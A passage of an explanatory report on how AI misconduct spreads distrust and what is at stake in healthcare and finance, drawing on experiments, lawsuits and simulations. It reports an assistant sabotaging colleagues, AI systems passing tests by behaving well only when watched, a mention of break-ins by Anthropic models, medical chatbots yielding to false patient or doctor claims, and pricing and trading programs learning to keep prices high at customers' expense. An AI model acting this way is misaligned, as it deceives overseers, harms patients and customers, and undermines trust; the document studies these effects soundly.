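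The second experiment, with 684 participants, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal, a name chosen to sound neither clearly human nor clearly artificial. Participants now rated both AIs and humans in general, whichever version they had read. The average ratings for expected immoral conduct were as follows:

| Whom participants rated | After the neutral act | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
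| The chatbot (first experiment) | 2.63 | 4.53 | +1.90 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | +2.63 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| Ezal as an AI (second experiment) | 2.38 | 5.17 | +2.79 |
| Ezal as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | +2.88 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

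In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputations of chatbots and human assistants as groups, and the difference between the two was too small to rule out chance. In the second, sabotage by an AI lowered people's opinion of AIs in general on all three scales, while sabotage by a human left opinions of humanity almost unchanged. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

The double standard is in how far opinions moved. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants still rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). They already expected a fair amount of wrongdoing from humans, so one dishonest assistant did little to change that view, but they had expected better from AI.

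Participants also judged the named AI less harshly than the named human, with ratings of 5.17 and 5.58 after the sabotage. The AI had the lower rating after the neutral act too, and the sabotage raised both by almost the same amount. Manoli and colleagues suggest that the name may have made people relate to the AI more. For the first experiment, they write that the chatbot's rating rose more than the human's, but the averages they report show the reverse. Neither experiment therefore gives good reason to think that people condemn an individual AI more than a person for the same act, but there is a clear difference in what people infer about other AIs and other humans.

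Manoli and colleagues suggest that this result may depend on how similar people think a group's members are. The group "humans" includes one's friends and family as well as history's villains, whereas many people see AI systems as much alike. The two experiments can't isolate this cause, because the second named the assistant, widened the group and had everyone rate both humans and AIs, all at the same time. The researchers also excluded nearly a fifth of recruits, many of whom had failed to identify whether the assistant was human or artificial, so the results describe attentive readers.

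The experiments measured moral judgements, not trust. Someone may think AIs are slightly more prone to wrongdoing and still rely on one at work. The experiments also compared the misconduct with an innocent act, so part of the damage to people's views of AI may come from the harm to colleagues, which an honest mistake could also have caused.

### Errors in government offices

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested the similarity explanation more directly, in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. The failures they studied were errors by public agencies, with no suggestion that the algorithm gained anything.

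In the opening study, participants read a version of a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, and the second group rated a person in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample that read about a different benefit, and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

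Every participant in these early studies read about a failure, so they might have expected algorithms to be worse from the start. A later study makes that unlikely. Some participants learned that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. The gap appeared again among participants who were not told this (5.28 for an algorithm and 4.39 for a person), but it almost disappeared among those who were (4.64 and 4.45). If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the gap, it should have appeared in both groups.

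Knowing more about AI didn't stop people from generalising from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms made no detectable difference to the gap. The relevant information was specifically whether an algorithm resembled the one that failed.

The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, participants rated the likelihood of error at 5.39 on average for an unsupervised algorithm in Ohio, but at 4.30 for an algorithm assisting a human decision-maker, about the same as for a human working alone. This suggests that human involvement reassures people, but it does not establish that the human would catch the errors. An agency could gain the same trust by adding an official who approves every recommendation without reading it.

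Longoni and colleagues also asked whether people would still apply for help. Citizens can rarely choose whether an algorithm or a person handles their claim, but they can decide not to make one. Participants were less inclined to apply for disability benefits after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. Parents and pregnant women asked about family assistance responded the same way, averaging 3.97 after the algorithm's failure and 2.93 after the person's on a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant less likely to apply. An algorithm's error in one state could therefore discourage people elsewhere from claiming money they are owed, although the participants were only imagining the claim.

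### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

The best field evidence comes from a scandal that did not involve AI. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and switched on full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. Engineers deliberately designed the software to do this, whereas an AI system might learn such behaviour from how it is scored. For buyers and regulators, the result was much the same as with an AI system that behaves well only under evaluation, because test results no longer reflected how the product behaved in normal use.

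*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the Volkswagen emissions scandal reduced what consumers would pay for other German carmakers' vehicles by $2,057 on average, and cut those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6%. Part of the method compares changes over time at carmakers exposed to the reputational damage with changes at carmakers that were not, so that a general slump in car sales would not be mistaken for an effect of the scandal.

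These buyers were spending their own money, so the result is harder to dismiss than a questionnaire rating. But it still depends on an estimate of what sales would have been without the scandal. If customers switched from German cars to those of the comparison makers, the difference between the two groups would exaggerate the fall. The estimate of what consumers would pay is less affected by this problem because it comes from a model of how buyers choose among competing cars.

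The damage spread among carmakers that shared a label buyers could see, in this case "German". These companies had relied on a shared reputation for engineering, and buyers may also have suspected that companies facing similar rules and competing for similar customers had cheated too. For AI, the equivalent label could be the developer's name, the country of origin, or simply "AI". We can't tell from the car market which label people would use. The study also doesn't include a comparable scandal caused by an honest engineering fault, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss was due to deceit.

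### When spreading distrust is reasonable

It can be rational to trust one AI system less because another misbehaved. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, can be used to calculate how far trust should fall. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an observer thinks 10% of AI systems are self-serving. A self-serving system has a 50% chance of committing a certain kind of misconduct during the observer's time with it, and any other system has a 5% chance of doing so by accident. Among 1,000 systems, 100 are self-serving and 50 of those misbehave, as do 45 of the other 900. A system that has misbehaved therefore has a 50/95, or about 53%, chance of being self-serving.

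The incident also raises the observer's suspicion of a second system that they have never used and that was not involved. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that it shares the first system's disposition, for instance because both rest on the same underlying model. If it does, the 53% applies to it as well, and if it doesn't, the original 10% still holds. The estimate for the second system is therefore 0.5 × 53% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 31%, roughly three times what it was before the incident.

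Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably.

| What the observer believes | System that misbehaved | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | 53% | 31% |
| Only a 10% chance of a shared disposition | 53% | 14% |
| The two systems certainly share a disposition | 53% | 53% |
| Other systems have a 20% chance of such an incident | 22% | 16% |
| Such incidents are equally likely in all systems | 10% | 10% |

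The second row resembles what Longoni and colleagues did when they told participants that the states' algorithms had little in common. The last two rows show why the cause of an incident matters so much. Anthropic first blamed the break-ins mainly on a badly configured test. When it later cited selective interpretation of evidence by the AI as another cause, it gave readers more reason to worry about related models.

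The same reasoning explains the Ezal case. People have observed other humans all their lives, so one more dishonest human assistant should hardly change their view of humanity. Most have much less experience with AI, so a single case can change their opinion of it a lot. This suggests that spillover should shrink as people get to know more systems, provided they can tell those systems apart.

AI systems vary in how far they share a disposition. Longoni and colleagues thought government algorithms were unlikely to resemble one another, since agencies build their own or buy from different contractors. That reasoning fails if the contractors all build on one company's model. Yet even models from one developer, though related, can differ, as Mythos 5 and two newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulated replay.

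Bayes' rule also gives a reason, apart from any feeling of betrayal, to expect deception to damage trust more than error does. In the example, a self-serving system stays clean half the time and any other system 95% of the time. If the observer then sees four more clean periods from the system that misbehaved, the estimate falls from 53% to about 8%. But if a self-serving system behaves well whenever somebody is watching, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory, it will have clean periods as often as an honest one. The observer then learns nothing from them, and the estimate stays at 53%. An honest system that has made mistakes can recover trust by performing well, but a system suspected of gaming its tests must also convince people that the tests show how it behaves when nobody is watching.

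### A model of trust and controversy

The Bayesian example has one observer and one incident. In society, people hear of incidents from one another, and one controversy can draw attention to the next. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, built a mathematical model of public trust in government AI that includes both effects. They chose its parameters rather than fitting them to surveys or news data, so its results are not measurements of public trust.

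The model joins two processes. In one, each person's trust at the next step depends on the trust of the people who influence them, on their own initial outlook, and on how much controversy they perceive:

*next trust = a × (trust of others) + (1 − a) × (initial trust) − b × controversy*

Here *a* is the person's openness to influence and *b* is the strength of their reaction to controversy. The other process describes the controversy itself, which consists of a constant background level μ and a fading memory of the past:

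*next controversy = μ + next memory*

*next memory = γ × memory + α × trust + β × controversy*

The number γ is the share of the old memory kept at each step, β is how much controversy leads to more controversy, and α is how much trust affects controversy. Controversy also lowers trust, so the two form a loop.

Lai and colleagues assume that α, the effect of trust on controversy, is zero or positive, because people pay more attention when a system they rely on fails. A positive α makes the loop partly self-correcting, since a scandal lowers trust and lower trust reduces the attention that feeds the scandal. The opposite assumption is just as plausible, because people who distrust a system may look harder for its faults and share them more readily. With a negative α, falling trust would increase controversy, which would lower trust further, and the model could become unstable under conditions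 where the published version is stable. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of α is a modelling choice.

Whether a disturbance dies away depends on the matrix of coefficients for everyone's trust and memory. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink at each step, and the size of the largest is called the spectral radius. If the spectral radius is below 1, trust and controversy return to their usual levels after any single shock. If it is above 1, almost any disturbance keeps growing.

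In the published simulations, the spectral radius, which is roughly the share of a disturbance that remains after each step, is close to γ + β. With the basic settings of γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, about 90% remains after each step, and the disturbance halves in roughly seven steps. If β rises to 0.49, about 99% remains after each step and halving takes around 69 steps. When β is slightly above 0.5, controversy grows without limit and trust falls with it. Real trust cannot fall for ever, so this last result means only that trust does not recover. A step does not correspond to any particular number of days or months.

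In this model, lasting damage comes mainly from controversies that people remember for a long time and that generate further controversies. The initial level of trust does not affect stability, so a highly trusted system may recover slowly or not at all, while a distrusted one may quickly return to its usual low level of trust. A single scandal, however large, cannot make a stable system unstable, because it changes the current levels of trust and controversy but not the model's coefficients.

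Lai and colleagues point out that trust may return because an agency repaired the harm, or because people stopped complaining without getting redress. The two cases look the same in the model because its equations have no term for whether the AI system deserves trust.

The model is useful mainly for identifying what researchers should measure. They could use news coverage and repeated surveys to estimate how long people remember an AI scandal and how often one scandal leads to another. Until they do, nobody will know whether public trust in AI is near the boundary. The model's assumption of fixed, linear responses may also prove too simple.

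### From attitudes to use

Most participants in the spillover experiments read a few paragraphs and answered questions immediately afterwards, with no benefits or working relationships of their own at stake. This design may exaggerate the effect, because the misconduct is all that participants learn about the system and it is fresh in their minds. It may also understate the effect, because reading about a cut to somebody else's home care is very different from losing one's own. The experiments are therefore more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size.

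It is also uncertain how long the effect lasts. Manoli and colleagues did not retest people weeks or months later, though they suggest doing so. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that an institution's loss of legitimacy can persist long after it withdraws a faulty system, citing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The case makes the argument plausible but doesn't show how much of the loss came from the algorithm and how much from the officials who wrongly accused thousands of families. Later events, such as an apology or a second incident, may also change how people remember the first.

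Attitudes may not predict use either. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* could abandon the model by ticking a box, and people put off by Volkswagen could buy a Toyota, so lost confidence led directly to different choices. Benefits claimants and employees whose companies have adopted an AI agent usually have no such alternative, so they would instead show their distrust by not making claims, checking answers twice or withholding information from the system.

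An operator could look for these changes in its own records. After a publicised incident involving another organisation's AI, an agency could compare applications, complaints and requests for a human decision in offices that use AI with those in offices that don't. This would measure how people with something to lose behave, and would show whether the half-point differences on Longoni and colleagues' questionnaires correspond to a few unfiled claims or to thousands.

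## What is at stake in healthcare?

A medical AI system can work against patients by predicting the wrong thing, by agreeing with someone who is mistaken, or by favouring the organisation that pays or sends the bill. The strongest evidence concerns a widely used product that predicted patients' costs, although hospitals needed to know how ill the patients were. Most evidence of harmful agreement comes from simulated consultations. The best-known dispute over an insurer's software has not reached trial.

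### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such product, which affected millions of people, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It scored patients by predicting their future healthcare costs. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the software predicted that this would continue. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

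Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One lives near a clinic and will use all of it, while the other struggles to get appointments and will use $6,000. A perfect forecast of costs would rank the first patient well ahead of the second, even though they need the same amount of care. Better forecasting would not help, because the problem comes from using cost as a proxy for the true objective, need.

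This makes the fault easy to miss. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted cost as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity tests would have cleared the software, since cost is reliable and well measured. To find the fault, an auditor would have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

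Obermeyer and colleagues did not show that anybody meant to disadvantage Black patients. But a payer has an obvious interest in knowing who will be expensive, and a ranking by cost is more useful to the payer than to the patient. The remedy was fairly simple once the manufacturer accepted the problem. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a much less biased version that predicted a combination of cost and health.

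### Agreeing with patients and doctors

A patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen might ask a chatbot why one is safer than the other. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 50 requests of this kind. All five could match the brand and generic names, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with every request, producing false medical information. The most resistant model, Llama3-70B, refused only 21.

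Simple instructions helped a great deal. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. After further training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests in a test about cancer drugs, up from 12, but it also refused five of 20 legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues consider that balance acceptable, though a hospital might disagree.

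Those models are now old, and newer ones do better. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and had a simulated patient insist three times on a particular diagnosis, without adding any symptoms or test results. When that diagnosis was wrong, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate rose to 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and said doctors had dismissed them in the past.

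Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind two popular free chatbots, adopted patients' false beliefs least often. When the belief was wrong but plausible, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named an invented disease, Sonnet 5 never adopted it and Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations, compared with 50.0% for the open model Gemma-3-27B.

Besides adopting the patient's wrong belief, models often abandoned their own diagnosis for a third one that nobody had suggested. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations about a plausible wrong belief. Some of this is instability, since Luna also dropped 19.5% of its most confident diagnoses when the patient asked only a neutral question. Changing a diagnosis can correct a mistake, but on questions adapted from medical licensing exams, both consumer models lost about 12 percentage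 points of accuracy overall under pressure from a patient with a plausible wrong belief.

Real patients would describe their symptoms less clinically than the simulated ones did, and Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. But more reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often built justifications for wrong suggestions backed by authority.

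Deference to doctors is a particular concern because hospitals count on doctors to catch an AI system's mistakes. If the system adopts a doctor's mistake, its answer looks like an independent second opinion but only repeats the doctor's view. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers to protect patients' data. After answering correctly, the models switched to a user's false claim in 9.0% of trials when the user said they were a physician and 5.1% when the user was a layperson. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

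It isn't settled whether authority makes models yield. Hazare, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, tested five leading commercial models on 200 invented cases and found that vulnerable users got more sycophantic answers than authoritative ones. The overall rate of sycophancy was 7.1%, ranging from 2.4% to 15.3% across models. In both experiments, models often gave in to medical students, who may be the users least able to tell that the first answer was right.

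Joe Riley's death shows what can happen outside a simulation. Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, used several AI tools to research his illness, according to *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Manoranjan and colleagues recount that an AI system wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication, which his oncologist's treatment would make worse. He refused the treatment. His son contacted two doctors whose study the AI had cited, and they said it had misdescribed their work, but Riley kept refusing until it was too late. Nobody can know what he would have decided without the AI, but it kept supplying apparent evidence for his mistaken belief after the specialists had rejected it.

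### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, an elderly man from Wisconsin, entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. An affiliate of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, covered him under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance programme for older people. The affiliate later stopped paying for his care. In November 2023 his estate and other families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital.

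In their *Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth took premiums for a proper review of claims and then substituted nH Predict for that review. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* reports that they also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth relies on the fact that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If all this is true, the software served the insurer at patients' expense.

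UnitedHealth denies the allegation. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the company uses the tool to guide families and care providers, and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan terms (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial, but denies any liability.

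The complaint derives the 90% figure from denials that patients overturned on appeal. If both alleged figures are correct, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Those appeals are weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that patients did not appeal, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A successful appeal also does not establish that the software caused the denial.

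No court has ruled on whether nH Predict decided claims or wrongly cut off care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the court ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over internal records that could show whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement.

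The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent other policyholders as a class. The case is expected to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, under the same order. According to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth has reserved arguments that federal Medicare law overrides the claims, that the plaintiffs did not complete the required appeals, and that they sued the wrong company. The case could therefore end without any finding about the software. Even a win for the plaintiffs might establish only that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who would review claims, not that the tool's estimates were too low.

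### AI scribes and the size of the bill

Hospitals also have a financial interest, but in the opposite direction. An AI scribe records a patient's conversation with a clinician and drafts the medical note. Staff or other software then turn the note into billing codes, and codes for more complex visits bring in more money. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

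AI scribes appear to raise revenue. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared adopters with non-adopters among 1,565 physicians in one health system. UCSF reports that adopters' output, measured in the units of work that determine payment, rose by 5.8%, and that insurers did not reject more of their claims. Advisory Board (2026) puts the gain at about $3,000 a year per physician. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers privately agree that scribes lead to higher coding.

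It is unclear whether patients and insurers are paying too much. Busy doctors may previously have left work they had done out of their notes, in which case fuller notes correct an underpayment. Some of the extra revenue may also come from seeing more patients. The steady rate of rejected claims doesn't rule out overpayment, because insurers usually check whether the note supports the billing code, and an inflated note would support an inflated code.

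Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits with high-complexity codes rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points. The analysis has no comparison group, the coding rules changed in 2021, and AI scribes spread widely only towards the end of the period, so the scribes can't explain the whole rise.

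Trilliant doubts that fraud explains the rise in billing, because fraud would require a conspiracy among developers or among doctors at unrelated hospitals. But if several hospitals bought tools that developers had tuned to produce well-paid codes, billing would rise at all of them even if nobody conspired and no doctor intended to overcharge. There is no public evidence that developers have done this.

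The direct way to test whether an AI scribe favours the hospital is to compare recordings of visits with the resulting notes and billing codes. A scribe that is only being thorough should sometimes lower a code, while a biased one would add complexity much more often than it removed it. Trilliant believes the digital record makes such audits easy. GAO is less confident because some tools keep neither recordings nor transcripts, and few independent studies have measured accuracy.

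### When the public blames the hospital

Hospitals also risk losing trust when AI makes an honest mistake. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to react to a missed diagnosis, varying only who had made it. In the first study, the 299 participants held the hospital most responsible when AI had worked alone (5.80 on average), less when a doctor and AI had worked together (5.10), and least when a doctor had worked alone (4.67). Their willingness to complain or sue followed the same order.

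The second study, with 602 participants, divided collaboration into three forms. The averages below come from Choi and colleagues. Higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of acting.

| Who made the diagnosis | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviewing its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
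| A doctor combining AI input with their own assessment | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| A doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Limited oversight made no difference to the hospital, and the effect of review after the fact could have been due to chance. Blame and complaints clearly fell only when the doctor formed an independent assessment and worked AI input into it, which brought them down to about the level for a doctor alone. The fall in willingness to sue was less certain (p = 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

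These results suggest that people want the doctor to do some of the thinking. This refines what Longoni and colleagues found about government algorithms, where a human decision-maker restored confidence.

However, doctors have a reason not to exercise independent judgement, because one who wrongly overrules the software may be more likely to lose in court than one who wrongly agrees with it. In an experiment summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When AI had missed it too, 50.0% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when AI had detected it.

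### Patients' trust in hospitals that use AI

For *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed a national sample of 2,039 American adults. Of these, 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them.

People with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI, while those who had experienced discrimination in healthcare had odds about a third lower. Knowing that AI can recommend treatments made no clear difference. The survey can't establish what caused these attitudes, but it suggests that patients' trust in a hospital's AI depends largely on their trust in the hospital.

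Nong and Platt's fieldwork dates from June and July 2023, before the lawsuit against UnitedHealth and the AI incidents of 2026, so it provides a baseline but doesn't measure their effect. The later *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 43.9% of some 13,500 hospital patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information. That figure concerns the technology, whereas Nong and Platt asked about the institution using it, so the two results don't form a trend. *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care* (Jackson, 2026) discusses a review of interview studies that found patients worried about privacy and about who would be accountable.

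Distrust can make care worse. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* describes a *Nature Health* experiment in which people who believed they were reporting symptoms to an AI tool gave poorer descriptions than people who believed they were writing to a doctor. Even an accurate system will give worse advice if patients tell it less. Tests on prepared cases, like those Manoranjan and colleagues used, can't detect this loss.

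### What health rules cover

American device law leaves out several kinds of AI used in healthcare. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease, but in 2016 Congress exempted software for administrative support. The exemption expressly includes billing, population health management, decisions on eligibility for benefits, and the use of past claims to predict future use of care. It therefore covers many of the uses in which software is most likely to serve a payer or a hospital, including tools like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Congress also exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition is a safeguard only if clinicians actually do the review. General chatbots usually fall outside device law too, because coverage depends on the use the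 maker intends.

For software that does count as a device, manufacturers must tell the FDA when it may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, normally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices do not. The system depends on somebody connecting an injury to the software. A patient whom an algorithm never selected for extra help has no obvious event to report, and software that works as designed but optimizes for the wrong target hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The rules also don't cover attacks on health data, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

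States have concentrated on insurers' decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision that denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's AI must also use information about the patient's own circumstances, not only group data. The law would stop a fully automated denial, but it would do less to prevent a reviewer from approving the software's recommendations in bulk, since it does not ensure that the reviewer disagrees when they should.

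State law also has little effect on Medicare Advantage because federal rules govern it. The federal Medicare agency told these insurers in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. The UnitedHealth case illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to check whether insurers obey this rule, since families see the denial but the evidence of how much the prediction influenced it is in the insurer's records.

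Other laws require providers to tell patients about AI. Since 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, and to explain how to reach a person. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first, or if the message is administrative, such as a bill. Texas requires providers to disclose when they use AI in treatment. A patient who reads such a notice learns that AI was involved, which Joe Riley already knew, but not what its developer trained it to maximise or whether it raised the bill.

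## What is at stake in finance?

In finance, AI systems are often set up to maximise their operator's profit, which can come at customers' expense. In simulations, pricing and trading programs have learned to avoid competing with one another without being told to, and profit margins at German petrol stations rose in a pattern consistent with this. There is much less evidence on automated financial advice, and nobody has observed a system learning to cause market turmoil in order to profit from it.

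### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Firms collude when they jointly keep prices above the competitive level. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs could learn to do this by trial and error. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and in each period their programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices. As input, each program received only the prices both firms had charged in the previous period, and it was designed to maximise only its own firm's profit. The programs could not communicate and had no prior knowledge of the market.

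The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of estimated values, called Q, for every price in every situation. Two firms with 15 prices each can produce 225 situations, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

*new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)*

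Here α is the weight on the latest experience and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The last term makes collusion possible because a price cut that earns a lot today gets a low value if it leads to both firms charging low prices. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest Q.

The programs raised profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what the firms would earn by acting as a monopoly, depending on the learning settings. In the main example, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit.

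Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program's firm earned less than it would have without the cut.

### A two-firm example

The study's demand formula can show why matching a high price pays. Suppose each product costs $1 to supply, and 1,000 potential customers choose between the two products and buying nothing. The formula then gives these profits per period:

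| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| $1.78 | $1.78 | $323 | $323 |
| $1.60 | $1.78 | $355 | $225 |
| $1.54 | $1.54 | $250 | $250 |

Both firms start at $1.78, a price the programs often settled on. If firm A cuts its price to $1.60, it takes customers from B and earns an extra $32. In the next period B charges $1.54, roughly the response in the simulations, and A also charges $1.54. A then earns $73 less than it would have at $1.78. With δ at 0.95, that loss is worth $69 when discounted, so the cut leaves A $37 worse off even if both prices return to $1.78 right after.

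A firm that cared much less about the future would cut its price. With δ at 0.35, the $73 loss counts as only $26, less than the $32 gain. This matches the simulations, where the extra profit fell to 16% at that setting.

At $1.78, customers pay 31 cents more than the competitive price of $1.47, and about 115 of the 1,000 who would have bought something at the lower price buy nothing.

### Whether it is really collusion

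Something other than retaliation may keep the programs' prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the response to a forced price cut, then examined the programs with learning switched off. They concluded that the apparent punishment deters only a price cut that no profit-maximising firm would choose. On their account, high prices last because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also shows mathematically that high prices can persist without punishment.

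Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for schemes that reward cooperation and punish undercutting. Customers pay the same when high prices persist without punishment, but the distinction matters to regulators because a test that looks for punishment would miss those prices. American law generally permits firms to coordinate without communicating, as *Learning to Charge More* explains. The cases that have reached US courts involved agreements between people. Poster sellers on Amazon, for example, agreed on prices and then wrote software to apply them.

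There are also doubts about how often this happens in real markets. In one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Prices start rising much sooner, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

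### Trading programs

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a similar result in a simulated financial market. An investor with private information about an asset wants to trade on it, but large orders move the price and reveal the information to others. Informed investors would therefore earn more as a group if they all traded cautiously, though each has a reason to trade more than the rest. Dou and colleagues replaced the investors with reinforcement-learning programs, which sustained profits above the competitive level.

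This happened in two ways. In one, the programs traded cautiously until a price movement suggested somebody had traded aggressively, and then traded aggressively themselves, much like the retaliation in the pricing experiment. In the other, the programs shared a bias in how they learned. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck would drop that strategy and rarely try it again, so they all gradually became more cautious. Either way, market prices reflected less of what informed investors knew.

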